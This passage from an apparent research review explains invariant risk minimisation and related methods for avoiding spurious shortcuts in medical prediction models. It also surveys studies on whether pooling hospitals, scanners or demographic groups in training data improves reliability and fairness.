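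An example from Arjovsky and colleagues, recast here in medical terms, shows what the comparison can reveal. Suppose exposure to a toxin causes an illness, and doctors set the dose of a treatment based on the severity of the illness. Severity equals exposure plus random variation, and the dose equals severity plus random variation with a variance of 1. Exposure and the random part of severity each have a variance of 10 at one hospital and 20 at another. The table shows the best weights for predicting severity.

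| Features used | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1 | 1 |
| Dose | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Exposure and dose | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

The fitted weight is the same at both hospitals only when the model uses exposure alone. Yet standard training would produce a model that relies almost entirely on the dose, because adding the dose cuts the average squared error at the first hospital from 10 to 0.9. That model would fail wherever doctors chose doses differently.

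In this example, Peters and colleagues' test would reject even the exposure feature, because the errors vary more at the second hospital. The test also has to check every subset of the features, about a million subsets for 20 features. And it needs features that someone has already defined, while an image supplies only pixels.

Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation to avoid these problems. The method learns a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, together with a classifier $w$ that uses those features. It minimises the total loss over all sources $e$, subject to the condition that the same classifier is the best possible one in each of them:

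$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in source $e$. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so in practice the method adds a penalty to the loss. The penalty measures how much each source's loss would change if the model's outputs were scaled up or down slightly. If scaling would lower the loss in one source, a different classifier would do better there.

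The researchers tested the method on coloured images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but 25% of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a rule based on the digit could be right only 75% of the time. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training source and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test data. Standard training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training sources and 17.1% on the test data. Invariant risk minimisation reached 70.8% on the training sources and 66.9% on the test data, close to the 73.0% test accuracy of a model given only grey images. The ten-point difference between the training sources was enough to show that colour was unreliable.

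### How many sources does it take?

Colour was a single spurious feature, but images from real hospitals can differ in many ways at once. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) asked how the number of sources needed depends on the number of spurious dimensions $d_s$. In their model, the input is a linear mixture of core and spurious features. Each feature is normally distributed around an average that depends on the label. The averages and variances of the core features are the same in every source, but those of the spurious features vary. The model assumes unlimited data from each source.

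They proved that, in this model, the best solution to invariant risk minimisation uses only core features if there are more than $d_s$ sources. If there are $d_s$ or fewer sources and the spurious averages are linearly independent, some combination of spurious features will look invariant, and using it lowers the loss.

Suppose there are two spurious features, the brightness of a marker and the contrast of the image, and both have the same variance everywhere. For each feature, the table shows how far the average for diseased patients lies above the midpoint between the diseased and healthy averages.

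| Hospital | Brightness | Contrast | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Second | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Brightness and contrast each have a different relation to the disease at the first two hospitals, but their sum has the same relation at both. A method that sees only those two hospitals would keep the sum. The third hospital exposes it, and no other combination of the two features passes at all three. In general, a combination with weights $p$ looks invariant if

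$$p\cdot\mu_e = c\,\sigma_e^2 \quad \text{for every source } e$$

where $\mu_e$ holds the averages of the spurious features in that source, $\sigma_e^2$ is their variance and $c$ is a constant other than zero. Each source adds one equation, and there are $d_s$ unknown weights. With 100 spurious dimensions, it would take 101 hospitals to rule out every such combination.

Nonlinear models face a more serious problem. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that matches the ideal one on nearly all the training data and incurs almost no penalty, but behaves like a model from standard training in any source that differs enough from the training sources. Avoiding this would require training sources that cover almost every variation the model could meet, and the researchers note that standard training should then work just as well. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*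 (2021) proves that the practical version of the method can fail even with infinitely many sources.

### Methods that need fewer sources

Later methods need fewer sources in similar linear models because they use more information from each one. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) compares how features vary together among patients with the same label. Its algorithm takes a small group of sources and keeps as many directions in the data as it can while making this variation match across the group. It then repeats this with a new group, where a spurious direction that matched by coincidence in the first is unlikely to match again.

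Each round removes a constant fraction of the remaining dimensions, so the number of sources needed grows only with the logarithm of $d_s$. The proof requires that the variation in the spurious features differ randomly between sources. Chen and colleagues proved that, under the same conditions, invariant risk minimisation can still fail with $d_s$ or fewer sources, and standard training can do worse than chance when the spurious links reverse.

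*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) introduces two simpler methods. The first averages the inputs of the positive examples in each source. Core features contribute the same amount to every average, so the averages differ only in spurious directions. The method removes those directions and trains an ordinary classifier on what is left. Like invariant risk minimisation, it needs $d_s + 1$ sources.

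The second method compares variances and needs only two sources. In the linear model, the covariance matrix (a table of how the features vary together) of examples with the same label is

$$\Sigma_e = \sigma_c^2 AA^\top + \sigma_e^2 BB^\top$$

where $A$ and $B$ describe how the core and spurious features enter the input, and $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance of the core features. Subtracting one source's matrix from the other's cancels the core part and leaves $(\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2)BB^\top$, which reveals all the spurious directions at once. If the variances are equal, nothing remains and the method learns nothing.

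More classes can also help, because each class supplies its own set of averages. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, proved that about $d_s/k + 1$ sources are enough for $k$ classes. The table compares the requirements for 100 spurious dimensions.

| Method | Sources needed | What has to differ between sources |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant risk minimisation | 101 | Averages and variances of the spurious features |
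| Comparing averages, two classes | 101 | Averages of the spurious features |
| Comparing averages, ten classes | 11 | Averages of the spurious features, in each class |
| Iterative feature matching | Grows with the logarithm of the dimensions | How the spurious features vary together, at random |
| Comparing variances | 2 | Variance of the spurious features |

The number of sources required ranges from two to more than a hundred, so the number of hospitals in a dataset is a poor guide to whether it can expose a shortcut. The smaller requirements also depend more heavily on the model being right. Chen and colleagues call one of their own methods, which needs only a constant number of sources, "extremely brittle". Real images are not linear mixtures of features, so Wang and colleagues applied their methods to features extracted by a trained network. This improved worst-group accuracy on several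 real datasets, but the proofs do not cover that use. Invariance methods as a whole have not consistently beaten standard training in fair comparisons.

Differences in prevalence cause another difficulty for medical data. If pneumonia is more common at one hospital than at another, the same ambiguous shadow on the lung implies a different risk at each. Even among classifiers that use only the lungs, no single one is then best at both hospitals, so invariant risk minimisation could penalise the core feature. The methods of Chen and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing patients with the same label.

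### A link that is the same everywhere

All these methods rely on differences between sources. Peters and colleagues point out that comparing identical sources rules nothing out. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point about splitting one large dataset at random, which produces two sources that differ only by chance.

Adding hospitals does not remove a shortcut that has the same relation to the disease at every hospital, even if the hospitals differ in other ways. Suppose half the patients at every hospital have a pneumothorax, and 75% of those patients have a chest drain, compared with 25% of the others. The drain then carries 0.19 bits of information about the disease in the pooled data, whether the data come from two hospitals or a hundred. Because this relation is the same everywhere, it would also pass every test of invariance, and the drain would count as a core feature under these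 theories.

A feature that never varies causes a similar problem. If every hospital in a consortium uses the same make of scanner, the data cannot show how a model will respond to another make, just as the data in Aaronson and colleagues' example, where a pixel was always red, could not show the effect of a yellow one. Adding a hospital with a different scanner would help. For the drains, the useful addition would be X-rays taken before treatment, which the existing hospitals may already have.

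## Does adding hospitals and scanners make medical models more reliable?

A second hospital gives a model more patients and more varied images to learn from. But if the disease is more common at one of the two hospitals, the model can also learn to predict the disease by recognising the hospital. Researchers have measured the net effect by training models with and without the extra data. Pooling usually keeps a model from depending on one badly matched hospital, but training on a single well-matched hospital often works just as well, and some additions make the model worse.

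### 108 comparisons on chest X-rays

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, used four public collections of chest X-rays, each with between 100,000 and 243,000 images: MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH collection and PadChest, which comes from a Spanish hospital. They trained networks to answer nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray showed pneumonia. They trained on each collection alone and on each pair, with three random seeds per model. Adding each of the other three collections to each of the four gives 12 comparisons per question, or 108 in all.

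Compton and colleagues tested every model on both hospitals in the pair and measured worst-group accuracy, with the diseased and healthy patients at each hospital as the four groups. This design favoured the pooled models, because the single-hospital models had not been trained on images from the second hospital. Even so, adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 43% of the comparisons (47 of 108). When the researchers cut the pooled data to the size of the original collection, that share rose to 51%, so part of the benefit of pooling came from having more images.

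Extra data almost always helped models detect an enlarged heart, but for pneumonia it rarely helped and often did considerable harm. Pneumonia was harder to detect, with a median worst-group accuracy of 16%, against 36% for an enlarged heart. Compton and colleagues suggest that a model has more to gain from recognising the hospital when the disease is hard to see. The source of the extra data also mattered, with NIH images doing harm in 59% of cases and MIMIC-CXR images in 33%.

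### The odds of edema

Pulmonary edema, or fluid in the lungs, shows how much a model can gain by recognising the hospital. Its prevalence was 26.01% in CheXpert and 1.23% in PadChest, which correspond to odds of 0.352 and 0.0125. A model that recognises the collection can therefore give a CheXpert patient about 28 times the odds of edema that it gives a PadChest patient, without using any evidence from the lungs. About 98% of the edema cases in the pooled data would come from CheXpert.

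Networks can easily recognise which collection a chest X-ray came from. One network distinguished images in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert from those in NIH and PadChest with 99.6% accuracy, using only an 8 by 8 pixel patch from the centre of each image.

Suppose a model perfectly combines the evidence from the lungs with the prevalence of edema in its training data, and predicts edema when the risk exceeds 50%. The table shows how strong the evidence must be to cross that threshold. A value of 10 means the lungs' appearance must be 10 times as likely in a patient with edema as in one without.

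| Training data | Evidence needed for a CheXpert patient | Evidence needed for a PadChest patient |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| PadChest | 80 | 80 |
| Both, and the model recognises the hospital | 2.8 | 80 |
| Both, and the model ignores the hospital | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Adding PadChest to CheXpert raises the bar for PadChest patients from 2.8 to 80, so the model will miss many more of those who have edema. Adding CheXpert to PadChest does not change the bar for PadChest patients and lowers it for CheXpert patients. This fits Compton and colleagues' finding that, for most diseases, the rarer the disease was in the added collection compared with the original one, the worse the effect on worst-group accuracy.

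To check whether the models used the hospital as a shortcut, the researchers sorted patients by whether the hospital alone would give the right answer. For edema, the "shortcut group" consists of CheXpert patients with edema and PadChest patients without it, and the "leftover group" is everyone else. A model that begins to rely on the hospital should become more accurate on the shortcut group and less accurate on the leftover group. Both changes occurred in 37 of the 47 harmful additions. In 44 of the 47, the patients on whom the pooled model performed worst were in the leftover group.

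### How much of the loss comes from the threshold?

Accuracy depends on the risk threshold above which a model predicts disease, and Compton and colleagues do not describe adjusting it. The last row of the table shows why the threshold matters. Even a model that ignored the hospital would need stronger evidence to predict edema after PadChest was added, because edema is rarer in the pooled data. It would miss more cases than a model trained on CheXpert alone, even if both ranked patients in the same order. The very low worst-group accuracies also suggest badly placed thresholds, since flipping a coin would be right about half the time in every group.

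The researchers plotted AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, but used only worst-group accuracy to count harmful additions. The 43% figure therefore does not measure how often models became worse at ranking patients. If a model still ranked patients well within each hospital, separate thresholds for each hospital, or the kind of recalibration Kina and Petersen used for chest drains, could reverse much of the loss.

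But a badly placed threshold is unlikely to explain everything. The shortcut group and the leftover group each combine diseased patients from one hospital with healthy patients from the other. A stricter threshold makes a model more accurate on healthy patients and less accurate on diseased ones at both hospitals, so it would not easily improve one group and worsen the other. Zech and colleagues also found direct evidence of worse ranking, since a difference in prevalence between two training hospitals lowered the AUROC at a third.

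### Balancing the two hospitals

If unequal disease prevalence causes the problem, an obvious remedy is to equalise it. Compton and colleagues removed X-rays without the disease from the collection with the lower prevalence until the disease was equally common in both. This can mean discarding most of a collection. To match CheXpert's prevalence of edema, a developer could keep only about 3,500 of PadChest's nearly 99,000 X-rays without edema.

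Balancing improved the pooled model in 45 of the 47 cases where adding a hospital had done harm, but the balanced model beat the model trained on one hospital in only 33 of those. Where adding a hospital had helped, balancing made the result worse in 26 of 61 cases, probably because balancing discards images. Across all 108 comparisons, adding a hospital and then balancing lowered worst-group accuracy about a fifth of the time. When the researchers held dataset size fixed, the share of cases in which balancing did harm fell from 27% to 16%.

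A model may also still rely partly on the hospital even when the disease is equally common at each one. For example, fluid might make the lungs look brighter on an X-ray, and one of two scanners might produce brighter images. With balanced data, knowing only the scanner doesn't help predict the disease. But the same brightness is stronger evidence of fluid if it comes from the darker scanner, so a model can improve its predictions by detecting signs of which scanner was used. Those signs may mislead it when a hospital buys a third machine.

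### Choosing a hospital to add

Compton and colleagues tested models at both hospitals. A hospital that wants a model for its own patients faces the narrower choice of whether to add another hospital's data. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied this choice in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, using eICU, a database of intensive-care stays at 208 US hospitals. For each of 12 large hospitals, they trained models to predict which patients would die, first on 1,500 of the hospital's own patients and then with 1,500 from another hospital added. They used logistic regression, a neural network and a method based on decision trees, and tested each model on 400 patients from the original hospital.

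The effect of adding another hospital's data depended on which two hospitals were paired. With logistic regression, adding patients from hospital 443 raised the AUROC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. Shen and colleagues mapped the change for every pair but did not report what share of the additions helped. Small differences mean little here because few patients died. At hospital 73, where mortality was 1.9%, a test set of 400 patients would include about eight deaths. Averaging over 25 models and data splits reduces this noise but cannot remove it.

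The researchers also worked out when an addition makes the training data less like the target hospital's patients. Let $\delta$ measure how far one distribution is from another, using any measure from a family called f-divergences. The distance from the training data to the target hospital is $\delta_{\text{old}}$ before the addition and $\delta_{\text{new}}$ after it, and the added hospital's own distance is $\delta_k$. If $n_k$ of the $n$ pooled patients come from the added hospital, then

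$$\delta_k - \frac{c\,n}{n_k} \ge \delta_{\text{new}} \quad\text{implies}\quad \delta_{\text{new}} \ge \delta_{\text{old}}$$

Here $c$ is how far the pooled data's distance falls below the average of the individual hospitals' distances, weighted by hospital size. If $c$ is zero, the pooled distance equals that average. For example, adding 1,500 patients at a distance of 0.5 to 1,500 at a distance of 0.1 gives a pool at 0.3, which is further from the target than the original 1,500 were.

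The constant $c$ is large when differences between hospitals cancel out. If one hospital has mostly old patients and another mostly young ones, the pooled data may resemble the target more closely than either hospital's data does. The condition then fails, so the lemma does not show that the distance will grow. Even when the distance does grow, this is only guaranteed to raise a theoretical upper limit on the error. The actual error can still fall, because the extra patients also help a model that has too few examples.

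To apply the idea, Shen and colleagues needed a distance that a developer could estimate from a small sample. They trained a simple classifier to tell a candidate hospital's patients from the target's, and averaged its scores on the candidate's patients. A score near 0.5 means the two hospitals look alike, and one near 1 means they are easy to tell apart. Across all pairs, this score had a correlation of −0.30 with the change in AUROC when a model trained at one hospital moved to the other, so it accounted for only about 9% of the variation. Differences in the patients' age, sex and race had no significant correlation with the change, even though the share of Black patients ranged from 1% to 53%.

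The score was still somewhat useful for choosing several hospitals at once. At hospital 199, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.842 when trained on local patients. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Adding a mixture from all the hospitals left it at 0.842. Shen and colleagues ran this comparison for only two target hospitals. At the other, hospital 443, adding data from even the three least similar hospitals slightly improved the neural network.

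A higher AUROC sometimes came with worse results for some patients. At hospital 199, adding data from the three similar hospitals cut accuracy in the worst-served subgroup of patients from 0.750 to 0.500, though the subgroups were small. At hospital 443, the same strategy raised accuracy in the worst-served subgroup from 0.583 to 0.833.

### Can a diversity score identify better training data?

Shen and colleagues' score compares two hospitals. Some researchers instead try to measure a dataset's diversity with a single number, hoping that a more diverse dataset will produce a better model. Sourget and colleagues tested several such measures on 108,076 PadChest images, using pneumothorax as the label.

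One of them, the Vendi Score, estimates how many distinct kinds of image a dataset contains. It starts with a table of how similar each image is to every other, divided by the number of images. If the eigenvalues of that table are $\lambda_i$, the score is

$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

A set of a thousand images scores 1 if they are all identical and 1,000 if they have nothing in common. A dataset split equally between two kinds of image, with no variation within each kind, scores 2. The score depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

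The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a dataset with a reference set. A network trained on ordinary photographs turns each image into a list of features, and the FID compares the averages $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$ of those features:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_{\text{ref}} - \mu \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_{\text{ref}} + \Sigma - 2(\Sigma_{\text{ref}}\Sigma)^{1/2}\big)$$

A low FID means the dataset resembles the reference set. In these experiments the reference was the test set, so the FID measured how well the training images matched the test images rather than how varied they were.

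The researchers trained models on all the images and on four subsets, then tested every model on the same mixed test set. The Vendi Scores in the table use features from the same network as the FID.

| Training images | Cases of pneumothorax | Vendi Score | FID | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 306 | 5.24 | 0.57 | 0.796 |
| Women | 110 | 5.19 | 2.81 | 0.762 |
| Men | 196 | 5.07 | 2.86 | 0.813 |
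| Philips scanner | 270 | 6.07 | 9.82 | 0.652 |
| Imaging Dynamics scanner | 36 | 3.96 | 13.17 | 0.546 |

The Vendi Score predicted model performance poorly. The Philips images had the highest score but produced the second-worst model, and no Vendi Score had a rank correlation with AUROC above 0.4 across the five datasets. The FID had a stronger correlation, 0.7 by the figures in the table. A measure based on the meaning of the radiologists' reports reached 0.8, but its values for the five datasets were identical to two decimal places. With only five datasets, a correlation of at least 0.8 would occur by chance about one time in fifteen.

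The researchers interviewed a radiology resident, who named the scanner as the main source of diversity in X-rays. Training on one scanner did seem to hurt performance, since leaving out the Imaging Dynamics images lowered the AUROC from 0.796 to 0.652. However, much of that gap may come from a shortcut, because only a model trained on both scanners can learn to associate the scanner with pneumothorax. Pneumothorax was about eight times as common in the Philips images, and 74 of the 77 cases in the test set came from that scanner. Ranking the test images by scanner alone would give an AUROC of about 0.73.

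Scoring each scanner's images separately removes the benefit of the link. On Philips test images, the model trained on both scanners had an AUROC of 0.636, against 0.607 for the model trained only on Philips images, so adding the second scanner helped little. On Imaging Dynamics images, the model trained on both scored 0.525, against 0.666 for the Philips model, which had never seen that scanner. The second comparison rests on three cases of pneumothorax, too few to be reliable. But Sourget and colleagues also tracked the predictions during training, and found that all three cases stood out for their low predicted risks when the training data included both scanners, but not when it included only Philips images.

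### Testing at hospitals left out of training

The best evidence in favour of pooling comes from intensive care. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning Prediction*, combined data on 334,812 stays from four datasets: eICU and single hospitals in Amsterdam, Switzerland and Boston. Their models predicted death, acute kidney injury and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When a model trained on one dataset was tested on another, its AUROC fell by as much as 0.20. Models trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth did roughly as well as the best model trained on any one of the three. This is useful because a developer usually cannot tell in advance which single dataset will work best.

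Pooled models still tended to do worse than models trained on local data. The AUROCs below come from an earlier version of the study, *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023).

| Prediction and test dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Death, Switzerland | 0.842 | 0.791 |
| Death, Boston | 0.861 | 0.833 |
| Kidney injury, Amsterdam | 0.885 | 0.856 |
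| Kidney injury, Switzerland | 0.826 | 0.683 |
| Sepsis, eICU | 0.741 | 0.711 |
| Sepsis, Boston | 0.816 | 0.787 |

The pooled models also often overestimated risk at the new site, so a hospital would have to recalibrate them before use. Rockenschaub and colleagues tried five training methods designed to find relationships that hold across hospitals, and none consistently beat standard training. One method raised the kidney-injury score on the Swiss dataset from 0.683 to 0.754 but lowered it on each of the other three datasets.

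Their results also show that a stable score can be misleading. A sepsis model trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.749 there and 0.769 in Boston, so it seemed to transfer without loss. But a model trained in Boston reached 0.824 on the same task. Sepsis was apparently easier to predict in the Boston patients, which hid the eICU model's drop in performance.

Training on pooled data from many more hospitals can bring a model's performance closer to that of a model trained on local data. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, found that a model trained across eICU hospitals transferred well to other hospitals in the database, even compared with models retrained on local data. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that with 208 hospitals to learn from, almost every new one resembles at least one in the training data. But all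 these hospitals are in the United States and contribute to the same database, so they may be more alike than hospitals chosen at random.

Training on data from two hospitals offers much less protection. Clifford (2020), in *The Future AI in Healthcare*, describes a 2019 competition in which teams used data from two hospitals to develop models that predict sepsis. The organisers also tested the models at a third hospital, whose data they had kept completely hidden. Scores there were much lower, and among the leading entries, results at the two known hospitals did not correlate with results at the hidden one. Clifford also shows that a mortality model trained on data from 25 hospitals performed unevenly across the United States, and particularly poorly in the south-east.

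Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, found no average gain from adding a second source of training data. They trained five kinds of network to detect signs of glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve, in photographs of the retina. They used three public datasets, training on two and testing on the third.

| Training data | Average AUROC on the third dataset |
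|---|---|
| Worse of the two single datasets | 0.661 |
| Average of the two single datasets | 0.702 |
| Better of the two single datasets | 0.743 |
| Both datasets | 0.695 |
| Both datasets, cut to the size of the smaller one | 0.712 |

Pooling again worked better than training on a poorly chosen single source, but not as well as training on a well-chosen one. The researchers had decided in advance to count a gain only if it was at least 0.02 and its confidence interval excluded zero, and neither pooled version met this standard. Each dataset had only 485 to 705 images, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Making larger random changes to the colours of the training images raised the average AUROC for a single source from 0.702 to 0.754. Colour was evidently one of the differences that mattered, and adding a second dataset did not provide enough of the right variation.

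Rahman and colleagues also tested their models on a fourth dataset, where every version performed at chance. The problem was probably the dataset, because even networks trained on it did little better than chance on it. The usual sign of glaucoma, an enlarged hollow in the optic disc, also hardly differed between patients labelled healthy and those labelled diseased.

Single-hospital and pooled models should be compared on the same patients. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), a study of models that predict antibiotic resistance, tested its Stanford-only models on a median of 18,869 samples from another hospital system, but its pooled models on only 3,729. The researchers warn that the two results are not directly comparable, and they ran a separate test of every model on the same samples. Comparing published scores is even riskier. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Models Versus Conventional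 Scoring Systems*, a review of models that predict deaths in intensive care, found higher average scores in single-hospital studies than in multi-hospital ones, probably because single-hospital studies more often tested models on patients like those in their training data.

### When another hospital is likely to help

Variety between hospitals can help even without extra patients. Schinkel, Bennis and colleagues (2023), in *Embracing cohort heterogeneity in clinical machine learning development*, showed that models trained on several groups of patients can do significantly better in new settings than models trained on the same number of patients from one group. This seems to contradict Compton and colleagues' size-matched comparison, in which 51% of additions were harmful, but they measured accuracy for the worst-served group, and their hospitals differed greatly in prevalence.

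The danger is smaller when the source of the data is only weakly related to the answer. *Deep Learning-Based Diffusion MRI Tractography* (2025) describes models that trace bundles of nerve fibres in brain scans. Everyone has these bundles, so recognising the hospital does not reveal where they are. A model trained on 20 people from six sites had a Dice score of 64.9% at five of those sites, while a model trained on 20 people from the sixth site alone scored 63.1% at the same five. The gain is small, and the six-site model had trained on data from those five sites, but there was no sign that adding sites did harm. The six-site model even did slightly better at the sixth site, which had supplied all of the other model's training data.

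For diagnosis, adding a hospital is more likely to help if the disease is at least as common there as in the original data. It is especially useful when the original hospital has too few cases for a model to learn the signs of the disease. Compton and colleagues point out that the benefit of extra cases can then outweigh the harm from a shortcut. The results from intensive care suggest that the added hospital should also resemble the one where the model will be used. In the published version of their study, Rockenschaub and colleagues conclude that good performance at a new hospital still depended on including compatible hospitals in the training data.

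Compatibility between hospitals also depends on the outcome being predicted. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* describes models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. The models performed very well on patients from many institutions but much worse at one new hospital, where models built in the same way from local data did well. Whether a child goes to intensive care depends partly on free beds, staffing and local rules. A model cannot learn a new hospital's rules from data from hospitals with different rules.

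The added images' labels also have to match. In *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021), Luo, Chen and colleagues trained a network to detect nine conditions in 28,673 chest X-rays labelled by radiologists. They then added 179,919 images from CheXpert, whose labels came from software that reads radiology reports. On the original hospital's test images, training on the larger dataset gave worse results for four conditions and no significant difference for the other five. The four were masses, nodules, tuberculosis and aortic calcification, none of which has its own category among CheXpert's standard labels. CheXpert's patients were also 12 years older on average.

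At hospitals outside the training data, the extra images had mixed effects. On PadChest, detection improved for three conditions, worsened for three and did not change significantly for three. For example, the AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.58 for fractures but fell from 0.66 to 0.55 for nodules.

Luo and colleagues got better results by adding detail to the labels instead. Radiologists had drawn a box around each abnormality, and the researchers trained a second network to predict these boxes using only the original hospital's images. On PadChest, its AUROC was 0.78 for both fractures and nodules. Even when trained on a fifth of those images, it detected fractures, nodules and masses better than the first network did when trained on all of them. The second network had a different design and used larger images, so the boxes may not account for the whole improvement. Drawing boxes takes radiologists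 much longer than marking an X-ray as healthy or diseased.

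## Does including more demographic groups reduce shortcuts and unequal errors?

A model can make more errors in one group of patients for two reasons. The training data may include too few members of the group for the model to learn how a disease looks in them. Or the model may have learned that the disease is rarer in that group, and use signs of group membership as a shortcut. Recruiting more members of the group can make up for a shortage of examples, but it removes the shortcut only if it also weakens the link between the group and the disease in the training data.

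### Equal numbers, unequal disease

Even when a dataset has as many women as men, a model can use sex to predict an illness if the illness is more common in one sex in that dataset. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models trained to detect peripheral artery disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the limbs, from scans of the calf muscle. Every training set had 24 women and 24 men, and 24 of the 48 people were ill. The training sets differed only in how many of the ill people were men. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a rule that labels every man ill and every woman healthy.

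| Healthy women | Ill women | Healthy men | Ill men | Accuracy of the sex rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 50% |
| 16 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 67% |
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 83% |
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 100% |

The networks could recognise sex from the scans (AUROC 0.75) about as well as they could detect the disease (0.79). The AUROC of models trained on the data in the last row fell by 0.21 when the test data had equal disease prevalence in both sexes. Models trained on the data in the first row performed consistently whatever the split in the test data.

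The study was small, with 147 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the disease AUROC ran from 0.60 to 0.94. Strengthening the link between sex and disease meant removing ill women, which also left the models with fewer examples of the disease in women. The design therefore doesn't fully separate the effects of these two changes.

### When a group has too few examples

*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment that isolated the effect of each sex's share of the training data. The researchers trained networks to detect 14 conditions in NIH chest X-rays. Each training set had 48,568 images, with the share from women ranging from 0% to 100%. They gave men and women the same number of cases of each condition, so knowing a patient's sex didn't help with the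 diagnosis.

Networks trained only on images of one sex did worse on the other. Even when the less common sex made up a quarter of the images, average performance on that sex was significantly lower than with balanced data. But networks trained on balanced data did about as well on each sex as networks trained only on that sex. Once the training set had about 24,000 images of women, adding another 24,000 apparently improved performance on women no more than adding the same number of images of men.

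Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for this pattern. If a training set has $n$ examples, of which $n_g$ come from group $g$, the error in that group is approximately

$$\frac{a_g}{n_g^{\,p_g}} + \frac{b_g}{n^{\,q_g}} + c_g$$

The first term falls only when data from the group itself are added, the second falls when data from any group are added, and $c_g$ is error that more data cannot remove. The constants $a_g$ and $b_g$ set the size of the first two terms, and the exponents determine how quickly each one falls.

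Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant, using 1 minus the AUROC as the error. The table applies their fitted values to a hypothetical dataset.

| Training data | Error, aged 55 and over | Error, under 55 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 patients from each group | 0.081 | 0.056 |
| The same, plus 2,000 aged 55 and over | 0.071 | 0.053 |
| The same, plus 2,000 under 55 | 0.081 | 0.050 |

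Data from older patients helped both age groups, while data from younger patients helped only younger patients. The fit also implies that halving the error for older patients would take data from 32 times as many older patients. These figures are rough because quite different parameter values can fit the same results.

The formula can also suggest how to divide a fixed budget. If group $g$ makes up a share $\gamma_g$ of the population and the exponent $p$ is the same for every group, the average error across the population is lowest when the group's share of the training data is

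$$\alpha_g = \frac{(\gamma_g a_g)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_h (\gamma_h a_h)^{1/(p+1)}}$$

For a group that makes up 10% of the population, with $p = 0.5$ and the same $a_g$ in every group, this gives a 19% share of the training data. Over-representing a minority can therefore be the best choice even for a developer who cares only about average performance.

### When balance makes little difference

More recent research has found groups for which balanced data are not enough. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, built training sets with precise mixes of age and sex, always with equal numbers of benign and malignant lesions. A standard network trained mostly on men did better on men. When trained on equal numbers of each sex, or on a majority of women, it performed about equally well on both.

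For age, by contrast, AUROC was highest for patients aged 50 or under and lowest for those over 80, even when the oldest group made up 35% of the training data and the youngest only 5%. The researchers suggest that wrinkles and changes in pigment make lesions harder to read on older skin. Their data cannot show how much adding older patients would help, because the training set weighted toward older patients had only half as many images as the one weighted toward younger patients. They repeated each experiment five times but ran no significance tests.

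Harder cases might also explain differences in error between men and women in chest X-rays. According to *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024), breast tissue can hide part of the lungs, which makes diagnosis harder for radiologists too. But *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) found that the gap between men and women differed strongly between the NIH and CheXpert collections. Anatomy should affect both collections similarly, so this points to differences in how the hospitals gathered or labelled their data.

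In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict when a group's share of the data will matter. They further trained existing networks on datasets of fixed size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. A network that detected pleural effusion in chest X-rays did equally well on older patients whether or not this further training included any. By contrast, a skin lesion network was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the further training included no images from that source.

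Neither a group's rarity in the original training data nor the network's initial performance on it predicted these differences. A better guide was how far apart the network's internal features placed the two groups before the further training. Let $Z$ be those features, $y$ the diagnosis and $A$ the group, and suppose that for every set of feature values $S$

$$\big|P(Z\in S \mid y, A=1) - P(Z\in S \mid y, A=0)\big| \le \varepsilon$$

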